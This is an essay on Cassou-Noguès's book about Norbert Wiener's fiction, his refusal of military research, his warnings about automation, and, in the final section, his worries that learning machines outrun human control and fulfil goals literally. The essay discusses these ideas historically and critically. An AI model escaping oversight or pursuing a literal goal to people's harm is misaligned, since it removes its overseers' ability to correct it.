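# Pierre Cassou-Noguès's "Les rêves cybernétiques de Norbert Wiener": Wiener's fiction, his warnings about machines, and AI

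## The book, its author and its subject

*Les rêves cybernétiques de Norbert Wiener* ("The Cybernetic Dreams of Norbert Wiener") is a 2014 book by the French philosopher Pierre Cassou-Noguès about Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the science of control and communication in animals and machines. Éditions du Seuil published it in the series "Science ouverte". Decitre's *Norbert Wiener*, a bookseller's page, gives the full title, which ends with *Suivi de "Un savant réapparaît"* ("followed by 'A Scientist Reappears'"). This is a French version of a detective story that Wiener left unpublished among his papers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and it comes after the study. On his website, Cassou-Noguès gives the book's English title as *Norbert Wiener's Cybernetical Nightmares*.

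Cassou-Noguès (born 1971) passed the agrégation in mathematics, the French competitive examination for teachers, in 1995 and took a doctorate in philosophy four years later. He spent ten years as a researcher at the CNRS, the French national research organisation, and has been a professor at the University of Paris 8 since 2011. In much of his work, he looks for the dreams, fictions and superstitions in scientists' archives, as he did for the logician Kurt Gödel in *Les Démons de Gödel* (2007). In *La Bienveillance des machines*, a review of a later book of his on digital machines, Delannay counts the Gödel and Wiener studies among Cassou-Noguès's major works.

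### Wiener and cybernetics

Wiener was a child prodigy. His father Leo, who taught Slavic languages at Harvard, educated him largely at home. He entered Tufts College at 11, took a Harvard doctorate in mathematical logic at 18, and joined MIT in 1919, where he stayed for the rest of his career. Before the Second World War he was known for work in many areas of mathematics, including a theory of Brownian motion, the random jitter of small particles in a fluid.

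The war turned Wiener towards machines. In September 1940, with German bombers over Britain, he offered his services to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, and he later designed an anti-aircraft predictor. Najafi, in *The Ontology of the Enemy, an Interview with Peter Galison*, describes it as a computing device to help gunners on the ground predict an enemy plane's position more precisely.

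The difficulty is easy to see with some round numbers. Suppose a shell needs ten seconds to reach a bomber that flies at 120 metres a second. The gunner must aim 1.2 kilometres ahead of the plane he sees, at a point the pilot may never reach, because pilots under fire swerve. But a heavy aircraft cannot swerve in just any way, and pilots have habits, so the past track holds some information about the future one. Wiener's approach was statistical. In a simplified version, the machine takes readings of the plane's position at regular intervals, multiplies each by a weight, and adds them up to get a forecast. If x(t) is the position now and h is the shell's flight time, the weights w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on should make the average of

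[x(t + h) − (w₀x(t) + w₁x(t − 1) + w₂x(t − 2) + …)]²

as small as possible over the kinds of flight the gunners expect to meet. The bracket holds the miss, the distance between where the plane goes and where the machine placed it.

Feedback means using the result of an action to correct the next one, as a thermostat does when it switches the heating off because the room has become warm. The forecast alone is not feedback. A gun crew uses feedback when it sees its shell burst behind the plane and shifts its aim forward. The pilot also uses it when he notices that the plane has drifted off his intended course, moves the stick, and checks the result before moving it again. The same description therefore applies to a pilot, a gunner and a servomotor. Wiener's work on the guns had no direct effect on the war, but the idea of feedback spread quickly after it, partly through the Macy conferences,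 small meetings that brought mathematicians and engineers together with biologists, psychiatrists and anthropologists.

Wiener named the new field in his 1948 book *Cybernetics*. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, his version for general readers, Wiener (1950) derived the word from the Greek for "steersman" and explained why he treated communication and control together. To control someone is to send them an order and then watch for return messages that show whether they have understood it and carried it out. He thought that giving an order to a machine was essentially the same. Mathieu Triclot (2006), in *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics*, calls the discipline a by-product of the war that tried to unite separate fields and engineering cultures under the term "information".

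By then Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had broken with military research. In January 1947 the *Atlantic Monthly* printed a letter from him under the heading "A scientist rebels", and he refused war work from then on. In the same years he wrote more and more outside science: a two-volume autobiography, a novel called *The Tempter* (1959), and a few short stories.

### A study of characters

Cassou-Noguès could have written about feedback loops and information theory. He chose the stories. Jean-François Chassay (2015), in *Les rêves cybernétiques de Norbert Wiener de Pierre Cassou-Noguès*, a review for the Quebec magazine *Spirale*, quotes the passage where he explains this. From the start of his inquiry, Cassou-Noguès writes there, he has left information theory and the scientific side of cybernetics entirely alone, and has kept to a marginal territory between science and fiction: "Je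 m'attache aux personnages de Wiener", roughly "I keep to Wiener's characters". (The review has two slips in it. Chassay names Actes Sud as the publisher and 1896 as the year of Wiener's birth.)

The book's purpose is historical as well as literary. Cassou-Noguès wants to know what the machine meant to people in the years just after the war, when it was entering science, the imagination and ordinary life all at once. Fiction is good evidence for this question because a story, unlike a theorem, has to show what a machine or a scientist is like. He had already written in *Mon zombie et moi* (2010) that fiction was, for him, the "vital element" of a philosophical inquiry.

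According to Chassay, the book covers Wiener's life briefly, in two pages, and uses his story "A Scientist Reappears" as its frame. In the story, a group of scientists track down a colleague who has vanished. Cassou-Noguès returns to their search repeatedly as he investigates the ambiguities of Wiener, who signed his fiction "W. Norbert". Some of these ambiguities are personal. Wiener had no religious upbringing and learned only at sixteen that he was Jewish, so universities saw him as a Jew although he had no Jewish tradition to attach himself to. He also went through several psychoanalyses. Chassay considers Wiener's ambiguity about machines the most fundamental. Cassou-Noguès writes that Wiener denounced the mechanisation of human beings in the automatic factory, a plant run by sensors and feedback in place of workers, but that his own research contributed to this mechanisation.

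*L'homme et sa formule* ("The Man and His Formula"), a talk from March 2014, shows this method in more detail. In it, Cassou-Noguès (2014) compared scientists' private writings with works of fiction and psychoanalysis. His slides open with an exchange from *L'Ève future*, Villiers de l'Isle-Adam's novel about an artificial woman. They then turn to unhappy private letters by John von Neumann, the mathematician and computer pioneer, and to Freud's essay on *Gradiva*, a novel whose hero is also named Norbert.

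A shared first name proves nothing, and the method can turn into collecting coincidences. But the slides also include stronger evidence in Wiener's own words. He recalled an illness in which he could not separate the pain, the flapping of a curtain and the unsolved parts of a mathematical problem. He concluded that almost any experience could stand in for a piece of mathematics he had not yet put in order, and he was quite certain that some of this work took place in his sleep, as a dream. His testimony that images contributed to his mathematics makes it reasonable to look for a connection between his stories and his science, though each particular link still needs its own evidence.

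### Where science stops

The method is based on the fact that it is often hard to tell whether Wiener is writing science or fiction. In a sentence that Chassay quotes from the book, Cassou-Noguès describes a scientist who wants to depict reality, not imaginary worlds, but who must realise that the reality of cybernetics is moving closer to science fiction and that the public takes it that way.

The evidence from Wiener's letters comes from Cassou-Noguès's article *N. Wiener et W. Norbert* (2013), which appeared a year before the book. Cassou-Noguès worked through the correspondence at MIT and found that Wiener rarely discussed the line between science and fiction in his essays but returned to it several times in letters. When his Russian translator asked in 1960 whether cybernetics was a new science or a new fiction, Wiener answered that he was "sufficiently prejudiced to believe that it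 is a new science". Readers had some reason to wonder, since an edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* had appeared with a comic-strip speech bubble on its cover advertising a great scientist's thoughts on "man's robot partner".

Wiener had loved Jules Verne as a boy and H. G. Wells as a young man. He corresponded with Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke, Frederik Pohl and Kurt Vonnegut. Yet the science fiction of the 1950s repelled him, and he said so when he declined, in November 1952, to write a preface for an anthology. He had two complaints in that letter. One was that the genre flattered its readers, who came away convinced they were thinking in precise scientific terms when they were doing nothing of the sort. The other was about what he saw as a limited supply of public feeling. People who had spent their emotion on flying saucers had none left for the question of how far to risk poisoning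 the atmosphere in an atomic war. He thought there was "more relevant thought" about the new age in the old folklore of fairies and magic. Tales of three wishes or of the magician's apprentice gained nothing, in his view, from a coat of scientific vocabulary. (What he took from the three wishes is a matter for his warnings about obedient machines.)

Wiener was also harsh about individual books. Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952), a novel about an automated America, refers explicitly to Wiener and takes up several of his themes. After reading bits of it, Wiener told the publisher that such a novel was inevitable and that different authors would probably write it four or five times. He made an exception for Asimov, admiring one of his detective stories, about scientific integrity, and hoping to write a novel with him.

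Cassou-Noguès observes that in the letters Wiener distinguishes science from science fiction by a kind of seriousness, which older literature had and the current kind lacks. Wiener does not define science by an inner property such as rationality or formal rigour. Cassou-Noguès draws the strong conclusion that in principle no clean difference separates science from fiction, and that this is why Wiener needed a pseudonym.

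This goes a little further than the letters do. In the 1952 letter, Wiener defines science as "primarily a way of thought and a response to problems" and says it is vital for human survival that people learn to tell it from popular babble. He plainly believed in the difference. But his definition doesn't exclude fiction, because a fairy tale can also be a response to a problem, and by his own account some old fairy tales were better responses than anything in the magazines.

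The pseudonym fits this more modest reading. Two of the stories appeared in an MIT student magazine in 1952 under the name W. Norbert, a transparent pseudonym that was not meant to conceal his identity. Wiener told the anthologist Groff Conklin in 1953 that he was happy for people to know who had written them, but wanted a trademark to set them apart from what he published "as a scientist and as an objective observer". He worried that he might one day write a hoax that would damage his reputation, or produce real scientific work that people could mistake for science fiction. The second worry is more interesting because it suggests that he did not expect the content of his science to identify it as science.

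A year later he told another correspondent that the name sharply separated his serious work from his light work. But "even this separation is not absolute", he wrote, because he did not intend to write anything that failed to express his real opinions, "albeit obliquely". This is probably the most useful line in the archive for Cassou-Noguès, because Wiener himself gives readers a reason to look for his views in the stories, though not to expect them in plain form.

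Cassou-Noguès also asks why Wiener's literary writing grew so much after the war. He wonders whether Wiener was an ageing mathematician short of energy, whether science had become unsatisfying after the atomic bomb, or whether science itself needed some other kind of writing to complete it. Wiener was already writing fiction before cybernetics. The archive has a few pages of a story from about the early 1920s on the thrill of being first to a discovery, and he worked on a novel about academic life from 1936 to 1943. Cassou-Noguès dates *I Am a Mathematician*, the second volume of Wiener's autobiography, to 1959, but the correct year is 1956, as given in SF Encyclopedia's *Wiener, Norbert*.

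### Sending a person by telegraph

The best-known example of Wiener writing on the border is a chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a book he signed with his real name. He warns that the chapter will contain an element of "phantasy", defends this with the example of Plato's cave, and then argues that one could in theory send a human being down a telegraph line.

Wiener argues that what makes somebody the same person from year to year must be the body's pattern, because its matter is continually replaced as food and air become flesh and old flesh passes out. The body holds this pattern steady through feedback, with mechanisms that correct drifts in temperature, salt and oxygen. Wiener compares a person to a whirlpool in a river, and to a flame rather than a stone. Since a pattern is a message, and people transmit messages all the time, he asks why a person could not be transmitted too.

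Here Wiener announces that he will "invade the realm of science fiction" and turns to Rudyard Kipling's "With the Night Mail", a story set in a future where air travel has united the world under an Aerial Board of Control. Wiener thinks Kipling foresaw a good deal but was too fond of engines, and so missed that moving information matters more than moving bodies. His example is an architect in Europe who supervises a building in the United States. Drawings go by facsimile, photographs of the site come back every day, and instructions go by telephone, so the architect can do his job without anything physical crossing the Atlantic.

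Wiener sees no absolute distinction between the transmission that sends a telegram and the kind that might send a living organism, since cells already copy their pattern when they divide. He acknowledges that the hereditary information in a germ cell alone would fill at least a set of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. A probe that scanned the whole body would also tend to destroy the tissue as it went, and somebody would have to keep the organism alive in the meantime. Wiener considers these technical difficulties and calls the idea itself "highly plausible".

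Wiener then denies that he wants to write a science fiction story. He says he wants to show that communication is fundamentally the sending of messages, and that transporting bodies is only one way of doing it. The thought experiment works for that purpose, though the example of the architect would have been enough. His claim about telegraphing people is bolder and has a gap. He had just accepted that one individual could split into two who share a past and then grow apart. If a scanner left the original unharmed, the telegraph would produce such a pair, and he does not say which of them would have travelled.

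Cassou-Noguès takes the passage as a sign of how Wiener worked, because Wiener uses a short story to introduce an important part of his doctrine, that one can abstract a person from the body. This reading is fair, but the passage is hard to discuss without the science. The step from "a person is a pattern" to "a person can be sent" depends on what Wiener meant by a message, and that belongs to the information theory Cassou-Noguès set aside in the book.

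## The scientist in Wiener's stories

Wiener published two stories in 1952, and three more survive from his years as a cybernetician, though parts of them are only a script. One of these three, "A Scientist Reappears", is in the style of Poe and Conan Doyle. Wiener probably wrote it in 1954, after a trip to Israel. The first part is a typescript with the name W. Norbert on it, and the rest is in Wiener's handwriting.

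### A formula on a tablecloth

Five scientists at a conference in Haifa go out to dinner and talk about micro-instrumentation, which we would now call nanotechnology. They find a formula scribbled on the tablecloth, and it is exactly the one they lack.

The diners examine it as Sherlock Holmes might examine a hat. The writer used i for the square root of −1, while people who work with electricity often write j because they need i for current. The diners therefore take him for an applied mathematician rather than a physicist. They eventually conclude that he is an American, probably Jewish, who began in mathematics, had a European teacher at the end of his studies and then moved into electrical engineering or physics. The description fits a colleague who vanished some years ago. They had supposed that he was dead or behind the Iron Curtain.

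They trace him to a nearby kibbutz, where he works as an optician. In Chassay's account, he recognises them and tries to shut himself in his house. One of the party gets in after him, and there are two shots. The man comes out and says that the optician went mad and attacked him, and that he fired in self-defence. But another of the scientists, a former policeman, seizes the man, accuses him of murder and explains how he had planned it.

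The dead man's journal gives the motives. He had fled because his research could help make new weapons. The killer, De Gratiansky, is his former assistant and had been stealing his discoveries. De Gratiansky comes from a once wealthy family and has kept its tastes but not its money. He had told the dead man that the days of the saints were over in science and that the new scientists would be "the bishops and the popes".

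Cassou-Noguès argues that Wiener put himself into this story twice. The narrator is an American visitor with "roving interests" who works on the theory of automatic factories, as Wiener did. The victim, like Wiener, went to Europe at the end of his studies and then moved towards engineering. His name seems to fit too, since "Wiener" means a man from Vienna and the vanished scientist is called Posner, a man from Poznań, in Cassou-Noguès's article. Another story has a stout, bearded, absent-minded American mathematician called Warshauer, which means a man from Warsaw.

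In Chassay's summary of the version printed in the book, however, the vanished man is called Lilienblum, which is not a town's name. Neither writer explains the difference. If Wiener settled on Lilienblum, the pun on cities is lost for this story. The journal is better evidence, because Cassou-Noguès found that the dead man's thoughts about how hard it is to remain a scientist after the atomic bomb match, word for word, what Wiener was publishing under his own name in the same years.

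On this reading, Wiener imagined his own murder, and the killer stands for what he called Megabuck science, which is run on big money, administration and military contracts.

### The refusal of 1947

Seven years before he wrote the story, Wiener faced the choice that makes Posner run. A researcher working on guided missiles at an aircraft company, which Triclot identifies as Boeing, asked him for a copy of a wartime paper. Wiener (1947) publicly refused in *A Scientist Rebels*. He granted that scholars customarily give information to anyone who seriously asks for it, but argued that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki this was no longer "a necessarily innocent act". He thought the atomic scientists had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they least trusted with it, and that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. So he would not send the paper, and he did not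 expect to publish anything else that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

The refusal can't have delayed Boeing for long. Wiener admitted the company could get the paper elsewhere with enough effort, and that he was protesting only for form's sake. In *Pure Science*, a column for the socialist paper *Labor Action*, Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honourable but "of limited utility", and thought that Wiener's critics had lower moral standards than he did but reasoned more consistently.

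It cost Wiener more. Wiener (1956), in *I Am a Mathematician*, recalled that a colleague with a flair for journalism had suggested sending the letter to the *Atlantic*, and that he might have hesitated if he had seen what he was committing himself to. He turned down a post in California on a computing project whose machines the armed services would have taken over for years. Having refused one military connection, he felt he could not keep another, so he withdrew from a conference on computing machines that Harvard was holding with the Navy. The organiser, Howard Aiken, simply ran a line through his name on the printed programmes. Reporters noticed, and Aiken decided that Wiener had plotted to discredit him. (Wiener places the start of all this in the autumn of 1944, which can't be right for the letter, since it mentions Hiroshima.)

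He also considered suppressing his ideas altogether, but concluded that this was impossible because they "belonged to the times rather than to myself". Other people would soon have them and might say less about the social dangers, so he chose to publicize them.

Posner gives up his career and chooses silence so that nobody can make weapons from his work, but his silence fails when he leaves a formula on a restaurant tablecloth. Cassou-Noguès concentrates on the murder. The tablecloth fits Wiener's reasoning at least as well, since Wiener had come to think that a scientist cannot keep an idea from getting out by hiding.

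De Gratiansky's side of the plot draws on a complaint that Wiener repeated for years. In 1958 he wrote an article for *The New Republic* titled "Science: The Megabuck Era", a megabuck being a million dollars. *Time*'s *The Danger of Importance* covers a lecture at Wabash College in Indiana in which he said that, until the war, most good American science had come from individual scholars who shared their work voluntarily. Radar and bomb projects, he said, then drew in every available young man, many not yet ready to work on their own.

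In the last chapter of his memoir, Wiener wrote that administrators then divided problems up so that no scientist could see what his own piece was for, laboratories made researchers punch a time clock, and higher salaries attracted people who cared about the salary first. He compared research by "mass attack" to monkeys at typewriters, who will eventually produce Shakespeare along with every possible kind of nonsense, so the real work is throwing the nonsense away. He thought there was a great chance that if a new theory of Einstein's rank arrived as a government report, nobody would have the patience to find it. Elsewhere in the memoir he wrote of the "popes and cardinals of applied science", which is nearly De Gratiansky's phrase.

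The contrast between the two kinds of scientist also existed in real life. According to Chassay, Cassou-Noguès sets Wiener against von Neumann, who was ready to do anything to fight the communists, and their opposition is typical of the Cold War. Triclot points out that Wiener also attacked the use of von Neumann's game theory to analyse society. Game theory is the mathematics of conflict between calculating players, and Wiener thought the results of applying it to society were scientifically simplistic and politically reactionary. He also moved away from computing, where most of the money was military, and worked on prostheses for disabled people.

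In his 2014 slides, Cassou-Noguès extends the contrast between von Neumann and Wiener to their minds. He quotes a description of von Neumann as a perfect instrument, with parts machined to mesh to a thousandth of a centimetre, whereas Wiener said he worked through pain and dreams. But the slides also contain evidence that the two men were less different. The steps of a proof often came into von Neumann's consciousness in the wrong order, and when he felt a sudden disgust at writing up a paper, he nearly always found an error at that point. Von Neumann is not a model for De Gratiansky either, because the bad scientists in Wiener's fiction are always venal and von Neumann's reasons were political. Cassou-Noguès sensibly declines to look for real-life models for them among Wiener's acquaintances.

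### The sympathetic man with the knife

Wiener's other stories don't fit a division of his scientists into saints and careerists, although this one, read alone, could suggest it. Cassou-Noguès encourages the division up to a point, noting that Posner, who grinds lenses in his refuge, resembles the philosopher Spinoza, also a lens grinder, whom Wiener called a saint.

In "The Day of the Dead" (1952), the careerist is Dr Smythe, the well-tailored and condescending head of the American Scientific Society, who comes to inspect a laboratory in Mexico. Dr Vasquez, one of the Mexican scientists, gives him a new poison derived from curare that paralyses him but leaves him fully conscious. Vasquez straps electrodes to Smythe's chest and head, sits down, lights a Havana cigar and explains, over several pages, how he will cut him up and kill him slowly. Wiener called this "a piece of human vivisection"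 in a letter to the anthologist Groff Conklin. He introduces Vasquez as "a man whom one cannot help liking, whatever he does".

"The Brain" (1952) opens at a gathering of doctors, one of whom has brought a patient with amnesia. As the patient's memory returns, he recalls that he used to be a neurologist. A limousine had hit his wife and son near their home. His wife died, and surgeons removed more than half of the boy's brain. The driver, a Mafia boss nicknamed "The Brain", offered the neurologist $50,000, which he refused. Later, gangsters forced him to operate on the victim of another accident. The victim was the boss, who did not recognise him. The neurologist treated the injury and lobotomised him during the same operation. An accomplice handed over $50,000 for the operation. When the boss woke up, he said he felt fine and raised the payment to $100,000.

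"The Miracle of the Broom Closet" (1952) is gentler. The head of a Mexican laboratory, recognisably Wiener's friend the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, buys some scrap metal for an experiment. His assistant Sebastian prays to his patron saint for its success. The experiment works, but no other laboratory can repeat it, and American colleagues attack the head of the laboratory in the journals. The scrap turns out to have come from a church. It may be the arrows that pierced Saint Sebastian, somehow magnetised by the assistant's prayers. "Under the Stone" (1960), notes for a novel, is about a young quiz-show prodigy whom a more ambitious rival pushes to suicide.

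Cassou-Noguès points out that the good scientists in these stories are the ones who operate, cruelly and needlessly, while a bad scientist such as De Gratiansky may commit an ordinary murder. He suspects that Wiener could not separate science from vivisection, even in the scientists he admired.

The three stories don't support this equally. The closest thing to surgery in "The Miracle of the Broom Closet" is a man handling old arrows, which is weak evidence. In "The Brain", the neurologist lobotomises a gangster for revenge, not to learn anything. Only "The Day of the Dead" really fits, because Vasquez is testing a drug. But even there, Wiener's double is the mild Warshauer, who pores over his symbols in the same laboratory. No character who resembles Wiener operates or experiments on anyone. It is still strange that Wiener, who hated what Smythe stood for, had a charming man torture Smythe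 to death over several pages.

### The guinea pig

Cassou-Noguès looks for the source of the image in Wiener's childhood. Wiener's father, a follower of Tolstoy and a strict vegetarian, kept the house full of tracts against vivisection, illustrated with pictures of tortured animals. The boy was terrified of mutilation and also sought out books that described it.

Wiener (1953), in *Ex-Prodigy*, the first volume of the autobiography, tells what happened in his last year at Tufts, when he was about fourteen. The students dissected cats with a textbook of human anatomy beside them. The textbook described how surgeons tie off an artery and how the blood then finds new channels around the block. Wiener and two or three others wanted to try it. They got a guinea pig through the janitor and tied off the femoral artery, the main artery of the leg, perhaps after giving the animal a little ether. They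 had not properly separated the artery from the vein and nerve beside it, and the guinea pig died. Their professor was furious, since the experiment was almost certainly a crime and could have cost the laboratory its privileges. Wiener, who had been the ringleader, found that he could give no account of his motives that would satisfy "the court of my own conscience". (Cassou-Noguès's article makes him eleven and has the boys steal the animal, but the autobiography supports neither detail.)

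Before publication, Wiener sent the manuscript to his psychoanalyst, Janet Rioch. In September 1952 she wrote back with "some mild concern" about the passages on the pleasure he had taken in the experiment and on his fear of mutilation. She added that Freudians would attribute the fear to castration anxiety, but she did not think that explained it. Wiener immediately asked his editor to remove the passages. The editor replied that he would do so if there were sound psychiatric reasons, but otherwise preferred to keep the episode because it was interesting. The episode stayed in, though Cassou-Noguès thinks Wiener may have shortened it.

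A year later Wiener wrote to his editor explaining why he had written the book. He had worked in the cold medium of mathematics, but as a man with warmth in his veins, and the age could not tolerate "the whole man". The Byzantine court had recruited its officials from among eunuchs, he wrote, but "We aim our knife more directly at the brain". Psychiatrists were performing lobotomies, cutting into the frontal lobes, as an office procedure. Wiener thought society did something similar to its scientists when it fed them just enough half-knowledge to keep them obedient to businessmen and threatened them if they thought about the consequences of their work.

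In this letter the scientist is the one who is mutilated, which is unusual for Wiener. Cassou-Noguès compares the letter with the stories and finds two incompatible accounts of the scientist. Writing as himself, Wiener says that society mutilates the scientist by forbidding him to be a complete human being, so he needs a literary double, W. Norbert, to express what science leaves out. But the stories he writes as W. Norbert are about scientists who mutilate other people. Cassou-Noguès concludes that science itself is guilty, because it cuts up what it studies and turns it into something less than human. Wiener needed a double because he could not say this as a scientist.

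The second half of the conclusion, about the pseudonym, is too strong. In *Ex-Prodigy*, under his own name, Wiener wrote that the guinea pig had made him aware of possibilities in himself "of cruelty and the delight in cruelty", which is a franker confession than anything in the stories. The pseudonym also hid nothing from anybody. And "The Day of the Dead", the story that fits the argument best, did not come from Wiener alone. It began as a film scenario, from an idea that he shared with his daughter Peggy and M. E. Chafetz, and he offered it to Alfred Hitchcock in February 1952. Trying to interest Hitchcock gave them a reason to include a scene in which a man is paralysed and a cigar is lit in front of him, whatever they felt about science.

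In *Knife in hand*, a paper for an engineering conference on Wiener, Cassou-Noguès (2014) made a narrower claim that is easier to defend. Images of vivisection appear throughout Wiener's writing, but only in the fiction of W. Norbert do people perform vivisections "with joy". Elsewhere he represses the images, ties them to guilt or hides them behind another subject. The confession in *Ex-Prodigy* fits this claim because it is full of guilt, while Vasquez feels none.

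### The mutilated successor

The step from a dead guinea pig to the fate of humanity depends on the work of N. Katherine Hayles, an American literary scholar. Hayles (1999), in *Liberal Subjectivity Imperiled*, her chapter on Wiener in the book *How We Became Posthuman*, argued that the most disturbing idea in early cybernetics was that the boundaries of a human being "are constructed rather than given". She illustrates this with a question the anthropologist Gregory Bateson asked his students, whether a blind man's cane is part of him. If a person is a system through which information flows, the skin is no longer an obvious boundary, since information about the pavement reaches the man through the cane. Wiener helped to start this way of thinking but worried about how far it would go. According to *Pernicious Couplings and Living in the Splice*, a review of Hayles's work, he redescribed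 the body as a pattern of information yet still wanted to keep the liberal humanist's control, in which a distinct individual directs his own life.

Cassou-Noguès finds the same tension in the stories and interprets it more darkly. He suggests that Wiener saw the posthuman, the being that succeeds the human once people are understood and altered as information systems, as a human with something cut off. This would explain why Wiener, whose science led towards such a being, wanted so fiercely to remain human.

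Cassou-Noguès supports this with a remark from the introduction to *God & Golem, Inc.*, which Wiener finished a few months before his death. Wiener wrote that he approached his questions in the spirit of the operating table, not of a tearful ceremony over a corpse. Cassou-Noguès takes this to show a scientist who has accepted the end of the human and still thinks of science as surgery. But surgeons operate on living people, usually to keep them alive, and Wiener may only have been asking for less sentimentality.

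The link between surgery and cybernetics is the weakest part of the argument. Describing a person as a pattern of information leaves things out, but the description does not by itself remove anything from the person. Vasquez uses a poison and a knife, and he would be just as dangerous if nobody had ever thought of the concept of information. In *Knife in hand*, Cassou-Noguès himself asked whether the image of vivisection can be related to the concepts of cybernetics at all.

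He also ends the 2013 article with an open question about the fear of science as mutilation. The fear may be peculiar to Wiener, a product of his childhood and his vegetarian father. Other people may share it without knowing it. Or it may be correct, if the technologies that improve a few human attributes prevent people from becoming many other things they could have been. Five stories and some letters can help assess the first possibility, but they are poor evidence for the other two, which depend on what people think and on what the machines do to them.

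## The machine that does exactly what it is told

### The factory without employees

In 1949 a large industrial corporation asked Wiener whether it should start making servomechanisms, devices that control a machine by feedback. He had no doubt about the technical answer, which was to build a small, cheap, fast computer and feed it readings from photoelectric cells, thermometers and other instruments. The computer would turn shafts that did the work, and sensors would report their positions back to it. Once a skilled person had programmed the equipment for a particular industry, it would lead to "the factory without employees", such as an automatic assembly line for cars.

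Wiener refused to advise the company. On 13 August he sent the same technical advice to Walter Reuther, president of the American car workers' union, in a letter that is now online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*. He guessed that automatic factories would cause a critical situation within ten to twenty years, or mass unemployment within two if a war forced industry to replace conscripted workers quickly. He offered to back the union, without payment, if it either got into the business before the corporations did and kept the profits for labour, or tried to suppress the ideas. As with his military work, he did not think his own silence would achieve much, because the ideas were "very much in the air".

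In the letter, Wiener also explains why workers who kept their jobs would suffer. Anyone who competes with slave labour, he argues, has to accept its conditions, whether the slaves are human or mechanical.

He did not want to save the jobs for their own sake. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener predicted an "abrupt and final cessation" of demand for purely repetitive factory work, and he thought such work a poor use of a person. If society used the machines for people's benefit and not just for profit, they could give people more leisure and a richer life. (Farm labourers would be safer for a while, he thought, because they cover a lot of ground and have to deal with varied crops and weather.)

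Wiener repeated the warning wherever he could. The *New York Times* commissioned an essay on the machine age from him in 1949, asked for one rewrite after another and never printed it, as Gizmodo's *The Lost 1949 Essay That Predicted The Computerized World We Live In* recounts. *Time* reported that he gave his "standard warning" to a society of managers at a dinner in Manhattan. His timetable was wrong, at least for the United States as a whole, where unemployment was about 3.5 per cent twenty years after the letter to Reuther.

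Wiener would have accepted much of Cassou-Noguès's charge that he strengthened the mechanisation he denounced. Cassou-Noguès mentions Victor Frankenstein several times in his book, but Chassay points out that Wiener, unlike Frankenstein, was well aware of the ethical problems. In a passage from *Cybernetics*, which Radical Notes has put online as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, Wiener wrote that the founders of the new science were in a moral position that was "to say the least, not very comfortable". Less than a year after *Cybernetics* came out, he wrote out the plan of an automatic factory for a man who did not know him.

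But the charge confuses replacing workers with mechanising them. An automatic factory replaces its workers, so hardly anybody is left inside it to mechanise. The older assembly line made a person repeat one movement all day. The automatic factory could mechanise people indirectly, through the competition that Wiener described to Reuther, and he thought this depended on who owned the machines. Cybernetics made such factories possible, but their ownership was a political question, which is why he wrote to a union.

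### A checkers player that beat its author

Wiener's later fears were about machines that, unlike the factory machine, change their own programs. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article for *Science*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what people have put into it. He also rejected the conclusion people drew from it, that they could always step in and change what the machine was doing.

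His main example was a program for playing checkers (draughts) by Arthur Samuel of IBM. Wiener (1964), in *God & Golem, Inc.*, his last book, explained how a program of this kind works. It gives each legal move a score and plays the move with the highest one. A simple version of the score is

merit = a × command + b × mobility + c × pieces

where command means how many squares the player controls, mobility means how free the player is to move, and a, b and c are weights that say how much each of these matters. If the weights never change, an opponent who finds a trick that works once can use it for ever.

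A learning program changes the weights. It keeps a record of its games, and from time to time it stops playing and looks for weights that would have given high scores to the positions found in games it won and low scores to those found in games it lost. Wiener mentions 9, 4 and 4 as one possible set of weights and 10, 3 and 2 as another. Suppose one move would rate 2 for command, 1 for mobility and 3 for pieces, and a second move would rate 3, 1 and 0. With the first set of weights, the scores are 34 and 31, so the program plays the first move. With the second set they are 29 and 33, and it plays the other. Nobody has told it to prefer that move. The preference came out of its past games, including whatever its opponents happened to do in them. (Samuel's program also looked several moves ahead, which this account leaves out.)

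After 10 to 20 hours of practice, such machines could clearly outplay their programmers, according to the 1960 article. Wiener added in 1964 that Samuel was no expert at checkers and could beat his program again after some instruction. Wiener still thought the period of defeat was important, because the designer had built in the method of learning but would have won easily if he had also foreseen all the habits it would produce.

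This is a good argument about foresight. Wiener also claimed that the machines had escaped from their maker's "completely effective control", but the example supports this only in a weak sense. Although Samuel could not predict the program's moves, he could switch the computer off, and the program only ever played legal checkers.

Wiener's argument also depends on speed. He wrote that people may eventually be able to understand any machine, but that this is little help if it takes them longer than the machine takes to act. In the same way, a driver's reaction is no help if it comes after the car has hit the wall. An off switch does not solve the problem, because somebody has to know when to use it. Wiener compared this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but he can't stand up because his brain gets no information about his body's position.

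His own industrial example doesn't fit this very well. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner, who learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The problem developed slowly enough that a monthly check of the warehouse would have saved him. Doug Hill gives a better example in *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* (2017). In May 2010, American share averages fell by nearly 1,000 points within minutes, in a chain reaction that investigators later blamed on computerised trading programs.

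### Two hundred pounds

A slow human and a fast machine would be a harmless pair if the machine had the right goal. Wiener explained why it might not by using old tales of magic, which he preferred to science fiction. He drew above all on "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by the English writer W. W. Jacobs.

A sergeant-major back from India shows a working family a dried monkey's paw that grants three wishes to each of three owners. The first owner's last wish was for death. The father wishes for £200. Soon afterwards, a man from the factory where his son works comes to tell the family that the son has died in an accident. The company admits no responsibility but offers them £200. The parents use their second wish to ask for their son back. When something knocks at the door in the dark, they use the third to make it go away.

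Wiener draws the lesson that magic is literal-minded. It grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". The father wanted £200 and a living son, but he mentioned only the money, because nobody would think to mention the son. Wiener expected automation, especially automation that learns, to be literal-minded in the same way.

The story proves less than this, though. A merely literal device would not need to kill anyone, since £200 could just as well turn up in a drawer. According to the sergeant-major, the holy man who made the paw wanted to show the folly of defying fate, so the paw is closer to a trap than to a machine. Without malice, literalness leads to disaster only when the ruinous way of reaching the goal is also the easiest or the one that scores best.

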